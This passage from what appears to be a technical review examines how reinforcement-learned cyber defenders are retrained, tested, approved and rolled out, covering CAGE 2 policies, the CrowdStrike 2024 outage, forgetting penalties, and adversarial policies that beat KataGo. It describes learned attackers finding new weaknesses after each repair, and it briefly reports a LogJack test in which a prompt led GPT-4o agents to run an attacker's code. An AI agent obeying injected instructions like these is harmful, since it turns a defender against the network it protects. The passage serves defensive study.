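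Simulators leave out many such details. *FOE-Dreamer* lists login delays, actions that only partly succeed, services that depend on each other, and ordinary user traffic. It also cites the original CybORG experiments, in which policies trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on the matching emulator, a test network that runs real software on virtual machines.

### Fixed inputs and outputs

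If stolen passwords are the cause, the defender may need a new action that resets the passwords used on a server. Most policies have no place for one. Lohn and colleagues describe the largest neural network in the winning CAGE 2 entry as having 62 inputs, 64 hidden units and 36 outputs, one for each action the agent considers. Each output has a weight for every hidden unit plus a constant, so one new action adds 65 numbers that training has never set. A new server that brought four inputs and three actions would add:

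4 × 64 + 3 × 65 = 451 untrained numbers

If the new weights were all set to zero, the policy would ignore the new server's alerts, but it would also give each new action a constant score of zero. It would then sometimes choose a new action because its other options scored lower, whatever was happening on the server. So the developer has to train the agent again, either from scratch or from the old weights, and training from the old weights risks making it forget what it knew. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues thought it was not even clear how to add or remove devices or actions.

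A learned policy may still be easier to extend than hand-written rules. In one UK defence project, researchers gave a learned defender more actions in a simulated denial-of-service scenario, and it soon reached near-perfect results. They found that adapting the rule-based defender it was competing with would have taken too much work, even for this simple problem.

A change to the network can also break a policy without changing the number of inputs. In CAGE 2 each input bit refers to one quality of one named host, so the policy learns habits for that host in particular. Wolk and colleagues tested this by changing the network after training. In one test they swapped the names of four user machines, along with their operating systems and the order in which the attacker would discover other hosts. In another they swapped two enterprise servers. Apart from the names, both networks were the same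 as the original. In a third test they kept the hosts as they were and gave the attacker extra routes from the user machines to the servers. The table gives average scores over 100 steps:

| Change to the network | Ensemble, B-line | Ensemble, Meander | Tuned policy, B-line | Tuned policy, Meander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 | −19.5 | −17.0 | −22.8 |
| Four user machines swapped | −54.5 | −27.6 | −27.3 | −23.4 |
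| Two enterprise servers swapped | −56.3 | −45.1 | −54.1 | −39.3 |
| Extra routes for the attacker | −19.4 | −19.3 | −16.7 | −23.1 |

Swapping two servers made the ensemble lose nearly five times as much to B-line. Decoys work only on particular operating systems, and Wolk and colleagues suspect that the policy kept setting up decoys that no longer suited the host. The defender that uses only Restore scored within a few per cent of its original result on all three networks, because it has no host-specific behavior. Even after the swaps, though, the ensemble lost less than a third as much as the Restore-only defender.

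Wolk and colleagues consider the two swaps the least likely changes in practice, because an owner usually knows some facts about each host and can put them in the simulator before training. The extra routes are more realistic and did much less damage. Their reasoning is fair for a new installation, but once the policy is in service, the company may replace a Windows server with a Linux one, and knowing about the change doesn't help a policy that has no input for it.

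### Policies that read a graph

KEEP avoids much of this problem because its graph-based policy applies the same small calculation to every host, using that host's features and those of its neighbours. A very simple version might score the need to restore a host as:

score = 3 × (alert on this host) + 1 × (number of neighbours with alerts) − 4

The policy restores a host if its score is above zero. If the host and two of its neighbours have alerts, the score is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, so the policy restores the host. The rule uses the same three numbers whether the network has 13 hosts or 1,300. Swapping the names of two servers doesn't affect the policy's decisions, and if the features include the host's operating system, the policy can choose a decoy that suits that system.

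Miles describes defenders of this kind that trained on networks written by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. GPT-4 produced 80 networks, averaging 24 computers each. The defenders did better on networks they had never seen as the number of training networks increased, which shows that variety in training helps. Miles doesn't compare them with fixed-input policies, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the graph.

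A graph policy can accept another server of a familiar kind, but a new type of alert still needs a new input, and a new action such as resetting passwords still needs a new output. Wolk and colleagues mention a cruder alternative, in which the agent sees a summary such as the rough percentage of compromised hosts. Earlier work found that such summaries carried over to new networks much better than separate bits for each host. But an agent that sees only a percentage can't tell which server to restore.

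### Training on real software

The developer could avoid the simulator's omissions by retraining on real software, but this is slow. Lohn and colleagues timed the CAGE 2 simulator and its winning agent at about 4.1 milliseconds per step, so four million steps would take less than five hours. A step in FOE-Dreamer's test network takes five seconds, so four million would take 231 days. Miles reports that, for another system, training in simulation and then transferring the agent was over 1,000 times faster than training in the real system.

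*FOE-Dreamer* tries to make realistic training affordable by needing less of it. Its test network has eight hosts, scripted users and two scripted attackers. (The paper calls it an "operational network", but no real company uses it.) Training repeats four steps:

1. The defender plays one game in each of eight identical copies of the network.
2. A model learns from these games to predict what the defender will observe and what reward it will get.
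3. The defender plays imagined games, using the model's predictions in place of the network.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy using the imagined games.

At 100 steps a game, plus the time to reset the machines, the eight copies can play at most about 3,900 real games in the three days allowed. Meijer's CAGE 2 defender trained on the equivalent of 40,000. The table shows the average score after three days against an attacker that withdraws when it suspects a decoy and one that usually presses on:

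| Defender | Cautious attacker | Bold attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| FOE-Dreamer without its separate models of users and attacker | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| IQN | −118 | −84 |
| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| No defence | −178 | −285 |

Rainbow and IQN are standard algorithms that learn directly from real games. FOE-Dreamer had a slight advantage over them because it also learned from a record of the attacker's actual moves, which nobody would have for a real intruder. The version in the second row has no attacker model, so it did not use that record. It still beat Rainbow, but by only slightly more than the scores varied between training runs.

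To upgrade its defender with this method, the company would need several copies of its network and a script that imitates the intruder, so the developer would still have to know how the intruder got back in. The trained agent faced the same two kinds of attacker in testing as in training. When it was unsure which one it faced, it sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting a host, needlessly interrupting users. The researchers leave deployment on a production network for future work.

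### The same recipe, three results

Retraining can produce a worse policy even if the simulator is accurate. Rice and colleagues repaired faults in KEEP's training program and ran it three times, changing only the random seed. One run ended at −189.97, about the same as the released policy's −191.34. The other two ended lower, at roughly −219 and −317.

The worst run lost 66% more than the released policy, while the CAGE 2 ensemble lost 38% more against RandomMeander than against Meander. The two challenges score games differently, so the comparison is rough, but an unlucky retraining could plausibly do more harm than the fault it was supposed to fix.

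The developer can train several policies and keep the best. If one run in three produces a good enough policy, eight runs give a 96% chance of at least one (1 − (2/3)^8). But three runs are too few to establish that rate, and the developer must test the chosen policy on new games in case it was lucky on the old ones.

Stopping training early to save time is risky too. Versions of KEEP trained without its check for busy agents were ahead after 100 updates in all four seeds that Rice and colleagues tried, then fell behind from 200 updates onwards. In another test, on one seed, a policy trained on a single network layout led at every earlier checkpoint but ended 70 points below one trained on fresh layouts. In both cases, a developer rushing to fix a weakness could easily have picked the worse training method.

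Even an obvious improvement to training may not help. The original training program generated 25 games for each update but learned from only five of them. Using all 25, with a fifth as many updates, reduced the shortfall against the released policy by about half on one seed and made no measurable difference on another.

### Testing and approval

The new policy has to stop the returning intruder and still handle every attacker the old one handled, since a fix can create a new weakness. The developer should also test it on slightly altered networks and count how often it restores healthy machines. If all the tests use RandomMeander, a policy that can't deal with a stolen password will pass.

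Changes to a learned policy are harder to approve than changes to a rule. A reviewer can read an edited rule, but retraining usually changes thousands of weights at once, even if the agent behaves differently in only one situation, so the reviewer has to rely on tests. Lohn and colleagues found that developers still needed guidance on which results to count as acceptable, and that the people who set the criteria may have competing interests. They suggest matching an agent's authority to the risk of its decisions and to how thoroughly people have tested it. By that standard, an owner who let the old version wipe servers without human approval would have to decide whether the new version had been tested thoroughly enough to be given the same authority.

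Approval can easily take longer than the training. Suppose retraining and testing take three weeks and approval takes six. Even instant retraining and testing would cut the total delay by only a third. Meanwhile, the company could add a hand-written rule that calls an analyst whenever the defender wants to restore the same server twice in one day. The rule would not repair the policy, but within hours it would have a person reviewing cases of the known fault.

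### Poor links and old versions

Some defenders are also hard to reach. Miles expects certain limits to hinder retraining on military equipment in the field, and those limits apply to updates too. For example, a vehicle's crew might refuse any change during a mission, or accept software only from a disk that someone has checked and carried aboard.

Some policies are small enough to send over a very slow link. The winning CAGE 2 entry takes up about 84 kilobytes, which a link of 2,400 bits per second could carry in under five minutes. An agent the size of the one that learned Dota 2 would take more than three weeks over the same link. Sending telemetry back may be harder than sending the policy out, and without telemetry the developer can't reproduce a fault or tell whether the fix worked.

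Customers with good links may still choose to delay an upgrade. CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each protected machine, and the sensor includes trained detection models. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that these models change only when the company releases a new version of the sensor. The company tries each release on its own machines, then gives it to early adopters, and finally to everyone. Customers can install the latest release or stay one or two behind.

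This protects them from a bad release but leaves some of them with known faults for longer. It also multiplies the work if the vendor repairs the older versions. If one retraining run in three succeeds, repairing three versions separately takes nine runs on average, followed by three sets of tests.

### CrowdStrike's July 2024 update

CrowdStrike also has a faster way to change what Falcon detects. It sends out small files of rules for matching suspicious behaviour, which don't require a new version of the sensor. On 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. The fault was not in a retrained model, and CrowdStrike describes the rules as separate from its AI detection, but the case shows what can happen when a security vendor changes a fielded defender everywhere at once.

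CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor release in February. The release introduced a type of rule that could examine 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the new rules in July required a specific value. A checking program passed the rule because it was written to expect 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the missing input, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

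CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, it put more than 8 million Windows systems into a cycle of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed. Ten days later, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before the update, a difference within the normal weekly variation.

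CrowdStrike had tested this type of rule with 12 automated test cases and a separate stress test, and four earlier rules had worked in service. But the tests and the earlier rules all shared the assumption that turned out to be wrong, so each success added confidence without adding evidence about the 21st input. A developer who tests a retrained policy only against the attackers it trained on makes a similar mistake. Microsoft's certification tests would not have caught the fault either, because they test a sensor with the rule files that exist at the time, and CrowdStrike wrote this one months after the sensor release that contained the fault.

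### Staged release and rollback

CrowdStrike had not released the rules in stages. It now sends new ones to a small test group, called a canary, and then to successively larger groups, pausing to collect measurements before each expansion. It can withdraw a rule if problems appear, and customers can choose when and where to accept one. If the July file had gone first to 1% of the machines it crashed, and someone had noticed the failures before the next stage, about 80,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8 million.

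Releasing an update in stages also delays protection. With four groups and a day's pause between them, the last customers wait three days for the fix while attackers may already be using the weakness. A vendor might reasonably shorten the pauses for an urgent fix, but even an hour's pause would have been long enough to see that the July file was crashing computers.

A canary would probably show whether a new policy restores too many healthy machines, because harmless alerts arrive every day, but it is much less likely to show whether the policy misses intrusions. Suppose a vendor has 3,400 customers, each of which suffers a serious intrusion once every two years on average, and tries a new policy on 34 of them for a week. The chance that any of the 34 has a serious intrusion that week is about 28%. To test whether the policy misses intrusions, the vendor could stage attacks on willing customers'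 test machines.

The vendor could also run the new policy alongside the old one, recording its choices without carrying them out. This is safe and shows where the two policies disagree. But it can't show how an intrusion would have gone under the new policy, because after the first disagreement the network reflects the old policy's choice.

If the new version does harm, an owner who has kept the old policy can reinstall it quickly, but it may no longer fit the network. For example, an old policy with fixed inputs has no input for a server added during the upgrade. Reinstalling the old policy also restores its original weakness, and it doesn't recover data from servers that the new version has wiped.

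A bad update can block its own removal. Some of the computers that crashed in July 2024 could not stay on long enough to fetch a corrected file. A response agent could cause the same problem by isolating healthy machines, since a machine cut off from the network can't download the old policy. Isolated machines should therefore keep a protected connection to the update server, and a program separate from the agent should handle the rollback so that it still works if the agent fails.

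### Detectors, policies and language-model agents

How much of this work an upgrade requires depends on the type of defender:

| | Detector | Reinforcement-learned policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual change | New training examples, features or threshold | New simulator, attackers or reward, followed by retraining | New prompt, tools or permissions |
| Main test | Stored files and traffic | New games, because its actions change what happens next | Stored logs, and new games if it can act |
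| Likely surprise | More false alarms | A worse policy from the same recipe | Different behaviour when the vendor replaces the model |
| Way back | Reinstall the old model | Reinstall the old policy, if it still fits the network | Restore the old prompt, if the old model is still available |

A detector is the easiest to test because files don't react to it, so a developer can run the old and new versions on the same million files and compare their verdicts. With a response policy, a different action at the third step changes the rest of the game, so the developer has to compare averages over many games.

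A language-model agent is the quickest to change. To deal with the returning intruder, the company could add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to reset a server's passwords after every Restore. If the agent already has a tool for this, the change could take effect within minutes, without a simulator or training run.

The same sentence may affect another model differently, however. In Shah's LogJack test, a prompt that pressed agents to act made GPT-4o run an attacker's code more often and Llama less often. If the vendor replaces the model behind its service, the company gets a different agent without changing anything itself. The new model may well be better, but the company's test results are for the old one.

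The company can ask the vendor for a version that won't change and test each replacement before switching, but it can't go back to a model the vendor has withdrawn. If the company runs a model with published weights on its own computers, it can keep that model as long as it likes, though an attacker can practise attacks on the same weights.

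## Does retraining against a known attack repair the defender?

A retrained defender may get through testing, approval and distribution, and then stop the intruder whose attack prompted the work. That shows less than it seems to, because the developer trained the new version on that very attack. A repair should pass three tests:

- The old attack fails against the new version.
- Earlier skills remain, so the new version still handles the attackers that the old one could handle.
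- A new attacker also fails, after training against the new version as thoroughly as the old attacker trained against the old one.

The last test, which is the hardest and least common, is to train a new attack against the repaired policy. Once the developer freezes that policy, it is a fixed target again, and an attacker can start training against it.

### Retraining KEEP

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, by Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (October 2026), reports the clearest attempt to repair a CAGE 2 defender. The researchers first attacked two defenders, CardiffUni and a CAGE 2 version of KEEP, the graph-based defender. CardiffUni won the original competition. It has one policy for B-line and another for Meander, and uses a hand-written rule to choose between them during the game.

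Each attacker trained against one frozen defender for 12,500 games of 100 steps. Its rewards were set by a behaviour tree, a branching checklist of the stages of an attack. The attacker received rewards for moving from the user machines to an enterprise server, for moving from there to the operational server, and then for using Impact repeatedly. The researchers trained each attacker four times and kept the best result.

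In some versions of the game, the attacker also has two actions that CAGE 2 lacks. One floods a machine's services to distract the defender, although the attacker can't make progress on that machine while the flood lasts. The other is a stealthy exploit, which the defender detects 10% of the time instead of 95%.

The table shows the share of steps in which the attacker successfully used Impact, averaged over 1,000 games. "Ordinary reward" means an attacker that trained on CAGE 2's own scoring instead of the behaviour tree:

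| Attacker's actions | CardiffUni, ordinary reward | CardiffUni, behaviour tree | KEEP, ordinary reward | KEEP, behaviour tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| With flooding | 4% | 61% | 0% | 43% |
| With stealth | 7% | 72% | 14% | 71% |
| With both | 24% | 67% | 15% | 63% |

B-line and Meander never succeeded against either defender, but a learned attacker that used no new actions kept the critical service disrupted for 66% of the time against the competition's winner. This may be partly because the winner had only two specialist policies to choose from, but the experiment did not test that.

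As with HMARL4 in CAGE 4, testing with a weaker attacker would have made CardiffUni look safer than it was, because an attacker trained with the ordinary reward succeeded only 3% of the time. The 0% against KEEP in the original game may be more reliable, because the better attacker failed too. But KEEP still lost 42.1 points a game to that attacker, compared with 14.9 to B-line and 16.8 to Meander.

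Potteiger and colleagues then continued KEEP's training against a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. They did this separately for each set of actions:

| Attacker's actions | Impact, before → after | Score against learned attacker, before → after | Score against B-line, before → after | Score against Meander, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% → 0% | −42.1 → −35.9 | −14.9 → −17.8 | −16.8 → −21.1 |
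| With flooding | 43% → 0% | −392.4 → −21.3 | −14.9 → −19.1 | −16.8 → −21.5 |
| With stealth | 71% → 8% | −757.5 → −55.2 | −14.9 → −24.9 | −16.8 → −21.7 |
| With both | 63% → 0% | −894.1 → −39.7 | −14.9 → −21.2 | −16.8 → −18.8 |

KEEP passes the first test convincingly. On the second, Potteiger and colleagues call the cost marginal, which is fair in points but less so in proportion, since KEEP's losses to the old attackers rose by between 12% and 67%. The largest rise came with the stealthy exploit, where KEEP lost 10 more points a game to B-line and 702 fewer to the learned attacker. If x is the share of games against the learned attacker and the rest are against B-line, retraining pays when:

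702 × x > 10 × (1 − x)

This holds for any x above about 1.4%. The result differs in the original game, where retraining improved KEEP's score by 6.2 points against the learned attacker but worsened it by 2.9 against B-line and 4.3 against Meander. If the three attackers were equally common, the retrained KEEP would do slightly worse than the one it replaced.

Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained KEEP against the attackers it had trained with, but they don't report training a new attacker against it. The figures of 0%, 8% and 0% therefore show only that KEEP learned to stop three particular policies. The researchers also left CardiffUni out of the retraining, because its rule for choosing a policy doesn't fit their method without major changes. Nobody has yet shown how to repair the defender that failed in the original game.

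### Forgetting

KEEP retained most of its earlier skill because its training still included B-line and Meander. Without them, it might have suffered from forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a model trains on something new. For example, one weight in a policy might control how readily it restores a host after a single alert. Quick restoring works well against B-line but wastes points against Meander, which spends many turns on user machines of little value. Training against Meander alone would lower the weight, and without B-line in training, nothing would raise it again.

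Keeping every old attacker in training prevents this, but the developer then has to maintain every old attacker and simulator, and each retraining takes longer than the last. Sylvester and de Lemos (2025), in *Knowledge Retention for Generic Reinforcement Learning Policies in Autonomous Cyber Defence*, tried a cheaper method at the University of Kent. They keep a frozen copy of the earlier policy and penalise the new one for moving away from it. Training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

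new loss = ordinary PPO loss + c × [(r − 1) − ln r]

r = new policy's probability of the action taken ÷ old policy's probability of the same action

The number c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old policy would choose Restore 40% of the time in some situation. If the new policy does the same, r is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the new policy chooses Restore 20% of the time, r is 0.5 and the part in square brackets is −0.5 + 0.69 = 0.19. At 4%, r is 0.1 and that part is 1.4, so the penalty rises steeply as the new policy chooses an action less often than the old one did.

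Sylvester and de Lemos trained CAGE 2 defenders on one scripted attacker for 600,000 steps and then on the other for 400,000. They repeated this with ten random seeds, with and without simulated users on the network, and tested each policy over 1,000 games of 50 steps. The arrows show the score against the first attacker before and after the second round of training:

| Order of training | First attacker, ordinary PPO | First attacker, with penalty | Second attacker, ordinary PPO | Second attacker, with penalty |
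|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meander, then B-line, no users | −25.9 → −46.3 | −27.9 → −23.3 | −18.2 | −21.5 |
| B-line, then Meander, no users | −18.0 → −37.1 | −12.6 → −21.7 | −20.8 | −27.1 |
| Meander, then B-line, with users | −26.7 → −31.0 | −25.0 → −25.7 | −19.2 | −23.8 |
| B-line, then Meander, with users | −24.9 → −70.0 | −24.6 → −31.2 | −30.0 | −28.2 |

The last row shows how bad forgetting can be. After ordinary retraining on Meander, the defender lost nearly three times as much to B-line as before. When it was retrained with the penalty, its loss to B-line rose by only about a quarter.

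The paper's headline improvement of 22.11% is the average of four gains in the combined score against both attackers. The gains range from 1.5% (third row) to 40.6% (last row), so the size of the benefit depends on how much the defender would have forgotten without the penalty. In three of the four cases, however, the penalised defender did worse against the attacker it had just trained on.

The order of training also affects how well the defender does against earlier attackers. Sylvester and de Lemos added a third script, Hybrid, which explores like Meander and later heads for the operational server like B-line. A defender trained on B-line and then Meander improved against both after training on Hybrid, and its loss to B-line fell from 31.2 to 21.3. But when the order was Hybrid, B-line, Meander, the final round of training on Meander raised its loss to B-line from 20.9 to 37.4. A stronger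 penalty gave better results in that case, but too strong a penalty stops the defender from learning about the new attacker.

The developer therefore has to choose c afresh for each repair. The method's main attraction is that retraining doesn't need the old attackers, but the developer can hardly tell whether c is right without testing against them. The penalty also compares the two policies only in situations that arise against the new attacker, so it doesn't directly protect responses needed only against an old one.

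Repair is also difficult because the old policy contains the fault. If the old KEEP ignored a certain pattern of alerts, the penalty would push the new KEEP towards ignoring it too. All three Kent attackers were fixed scripts, so the experiments measure how well a defender keeps its earlier skills. They don't test whether a new attacker could beat it.

### Repairs to KataGo

The best evidence on new attackers comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo did not train during the attack. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to see how it would play, but could not see its weights. KataGo looks ahead before each move, and when it examines 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

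The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not look ahead. They then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Another attacker, trained against the version with the rule, found a completely different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the threat only one move before the capture. The new attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo did not look ahead and about 96% when it examined 4,096 positions. The attacker played Go poorly enough that human amateurs could beat it.

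KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued the contest against later versions. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with the number of positions KataGo examined per move in brackets:

| KataGo version | Added to its training | Old attack | New attack |
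|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nothing | – | Ring: 97% (4,096) |
| May 2023 | Ring positions | 0% (32) | Altered ring: 47% (4,096) |
| December 2023 | More ring positions | – | Altered ring: 65% (4,096); gift: 91% (512) |
| May 2024 | Positions from both December attacks | Ring: 3% (4,096); gift: 0% (512) | Larger ring: 75% (4,096) |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to capture one back. The repair of May 2024 almost completely stopped this attack and December's ring attack, and the repaired version was also stronger than its predecessors. But a new attacker won three-quarters of its games against the repaired version, and still won 56% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions.

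Tseng and colleagues produced that attacker by training the May 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor). This additional training took less than 1% of the computing that went into the KataGo version the attacker beat. Even after a repair stops an attack, the attacker may therefore need little further training to find another.

A human player would see little difference between the ring attacks and would defend against all of them in the same way. KataGo learned to handle the rings it saw in training but not the general lesson that an opponent can capture a ring. To test whether this weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a different type, a vision transformer. A ring attack still beat it in 78% of games.

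### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If one repair leaves similar attacks open, a developer could try to eliminate them by alternating attack and repair. Tseng and colleagues did this nine times with the 2022 version of KataGo. In each round, they retrained KataGo by having it play the latest attacker in 18% of its games and itself in the rest. They then froze the retrained KataGo and trained the attacker against it.

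The retrained versions usually beat all the earlier attackers. But the ninth attacker, which no version had trained against, won 59% of games when the final version examined 4,096 positions and 42% when it examined 65,536. The final version was also somewhat weaker in general play, losing 66% of games against the original KataGo with equal search.

The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as many. Nearly all the compute therefore went into finding weaknesses, not repairing them. Easy repair is of limited help to a developer who wants to find the attacks first, because the developer has to keep searching until none are left, while an intruder needs to find only one.

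The rounds also show how easily the third test can give a false pass. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight made little progress, but the ninth attacker later beat all three of the KataGo versions they had faced. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the earlier attackers had got stuck, rather than that KataGo had become robust.

Two separate attackers, trained against the final version without practising on the versions in between, won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. A tester with only those two attackers could have concluded that more search had solved the problem, even though the ninth attacker was winning 59% of games at 4,096 positions. Several attackers with different starting points make a better test than one attacker with a long training run.

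Repeated rounds of attack and retraining can also cycle. In the game with the runner and the blocker, Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against the adversarial blocker. A runner trained only against that blocker learned to beat it but forgot how to beat an ordinary one, and training against both restored the lost skill. Another round of attack then produced a new blocker that beat the retrained runner but lost to the original runner. As in rock-paper-scissors, a policy can beat its current opponent without being better than earlier policies. The double oracle algorithm addresses this by keeping every earlier strategy in the set of possible opponents.

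The first adversarial blocker had won without touching the runner, but the new one had to physically get in its way, which is closer to what a blocker is supposed to do. Gleave and colleagues found this hopeful and suggested that repeated retraining might protect against a range of adversaries. Later experiments in Go only partly support that suggestion, because nine rounds of retraining made new attacks harder to find but did not eliminate them.

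### From Go to computer networks

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be an easy setting for making a defender robust. KataGo plays far better than any human, its opponent has only a few hundred legal moves per turn, and the board shows everything that matters. If retraining fails there, they argue, it will probably fail in messier settings too. The argument is strongest where it concerns how neural networks learn, because a CAGE defender also learns from examples and has trained far less than KataGo. Rivas and Piplai's traffic detector also recovered after each retraining and then failed against the next attacker.

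The argument is weaker on how attackers search, because a computer network hides information from both sides. The Go attackers plan by imagining a move, using KataGo's neural network to predict the reply, and working out exactly which position follows. An intruder can't do this reliably without knowing which services are decoys or what the defender has noticed. The attackers in CAGE 2 learned by trial and error instead, and one of them beat CardiffUni despite the hidden information.

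Hidden information also limits what retraining can achieve. KataGo could see the whole ring but misjudged it, so better training could in principle correct the mistake. When KEEP faces the stealthy exploit, nine out of ten intrusions cause no alert. Retraining can teach KEEP to act more cautiously on what little it sees, and may have done so, since its score against B-line got worse. But retraining can't recover information that the telemetry doesn't contain, so a better sensor might help more.

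An attacker's options on a network change from one repair to the next, unlike the rules of Go. KEEP went from 0% to 71% when the attacker gained a single new action. A defender that passed all three tests would have passed them only for the actions tested, so the owner would need to repeat the tests whenever the attacker gained new ones.

Owners can also change the rules, and KataGo's history suggests that they should. The rule against early passing was the only repair that fully stopped an attack. Wang and colleagues checked that the ring attacker won none of its games through the passing trick. The owner of a computer network can set many more rules, such as removing a service the intruder exploited or forbidding the defender to wipe the operational server without approval. Such a rule keeps working however retraining changes the policy. But it covers only the attack its author thought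 of, and the ring attack appeared after the passing rule was in place.

The largest difference may be the price of failure. A Go attacker that loses a game starts another one, so a win rate of 47% leaves KataGo badly exposed. An intruder who fails may lose access to the network, reveal a valuable exploit or get caught. Suppose a successful intrusion earns $100,000 and a failed one costs $20,000. With p as the chance of success, an attempt is worth making when:

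p × 100,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000

This requires p to be above 1/6, or about 17%. If the Go figures applied, cutting an old attack's success rate from 65% to 3% would make it unprofitable, as would cutting it only to 15%. So even a partial repair can be useful to a network's owner. But for an attacker who automates the attacks and loses only $100 with each failure, the threshold is about 0.1%, and even an attack that succeeds 3% of the time would be worth repeating.

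An attacker faces these consequences only after failing on a real network, so one who can practise on a copy, as the Go attackers did, avoids most of them.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that the defender keep changing while attackers are learning to beat it. An attacker's private copy would then go out of date, making practice against it less useful, but learning from live attacks brings back the risk of poisoning. A vendor could avoid much of that risk by training several versions in advance and switching between them, though it would have to run all three tests on every version. Switching also might not stop a similar attack, since the attackers in Go beat many versions of KataGo with variations on one idea.
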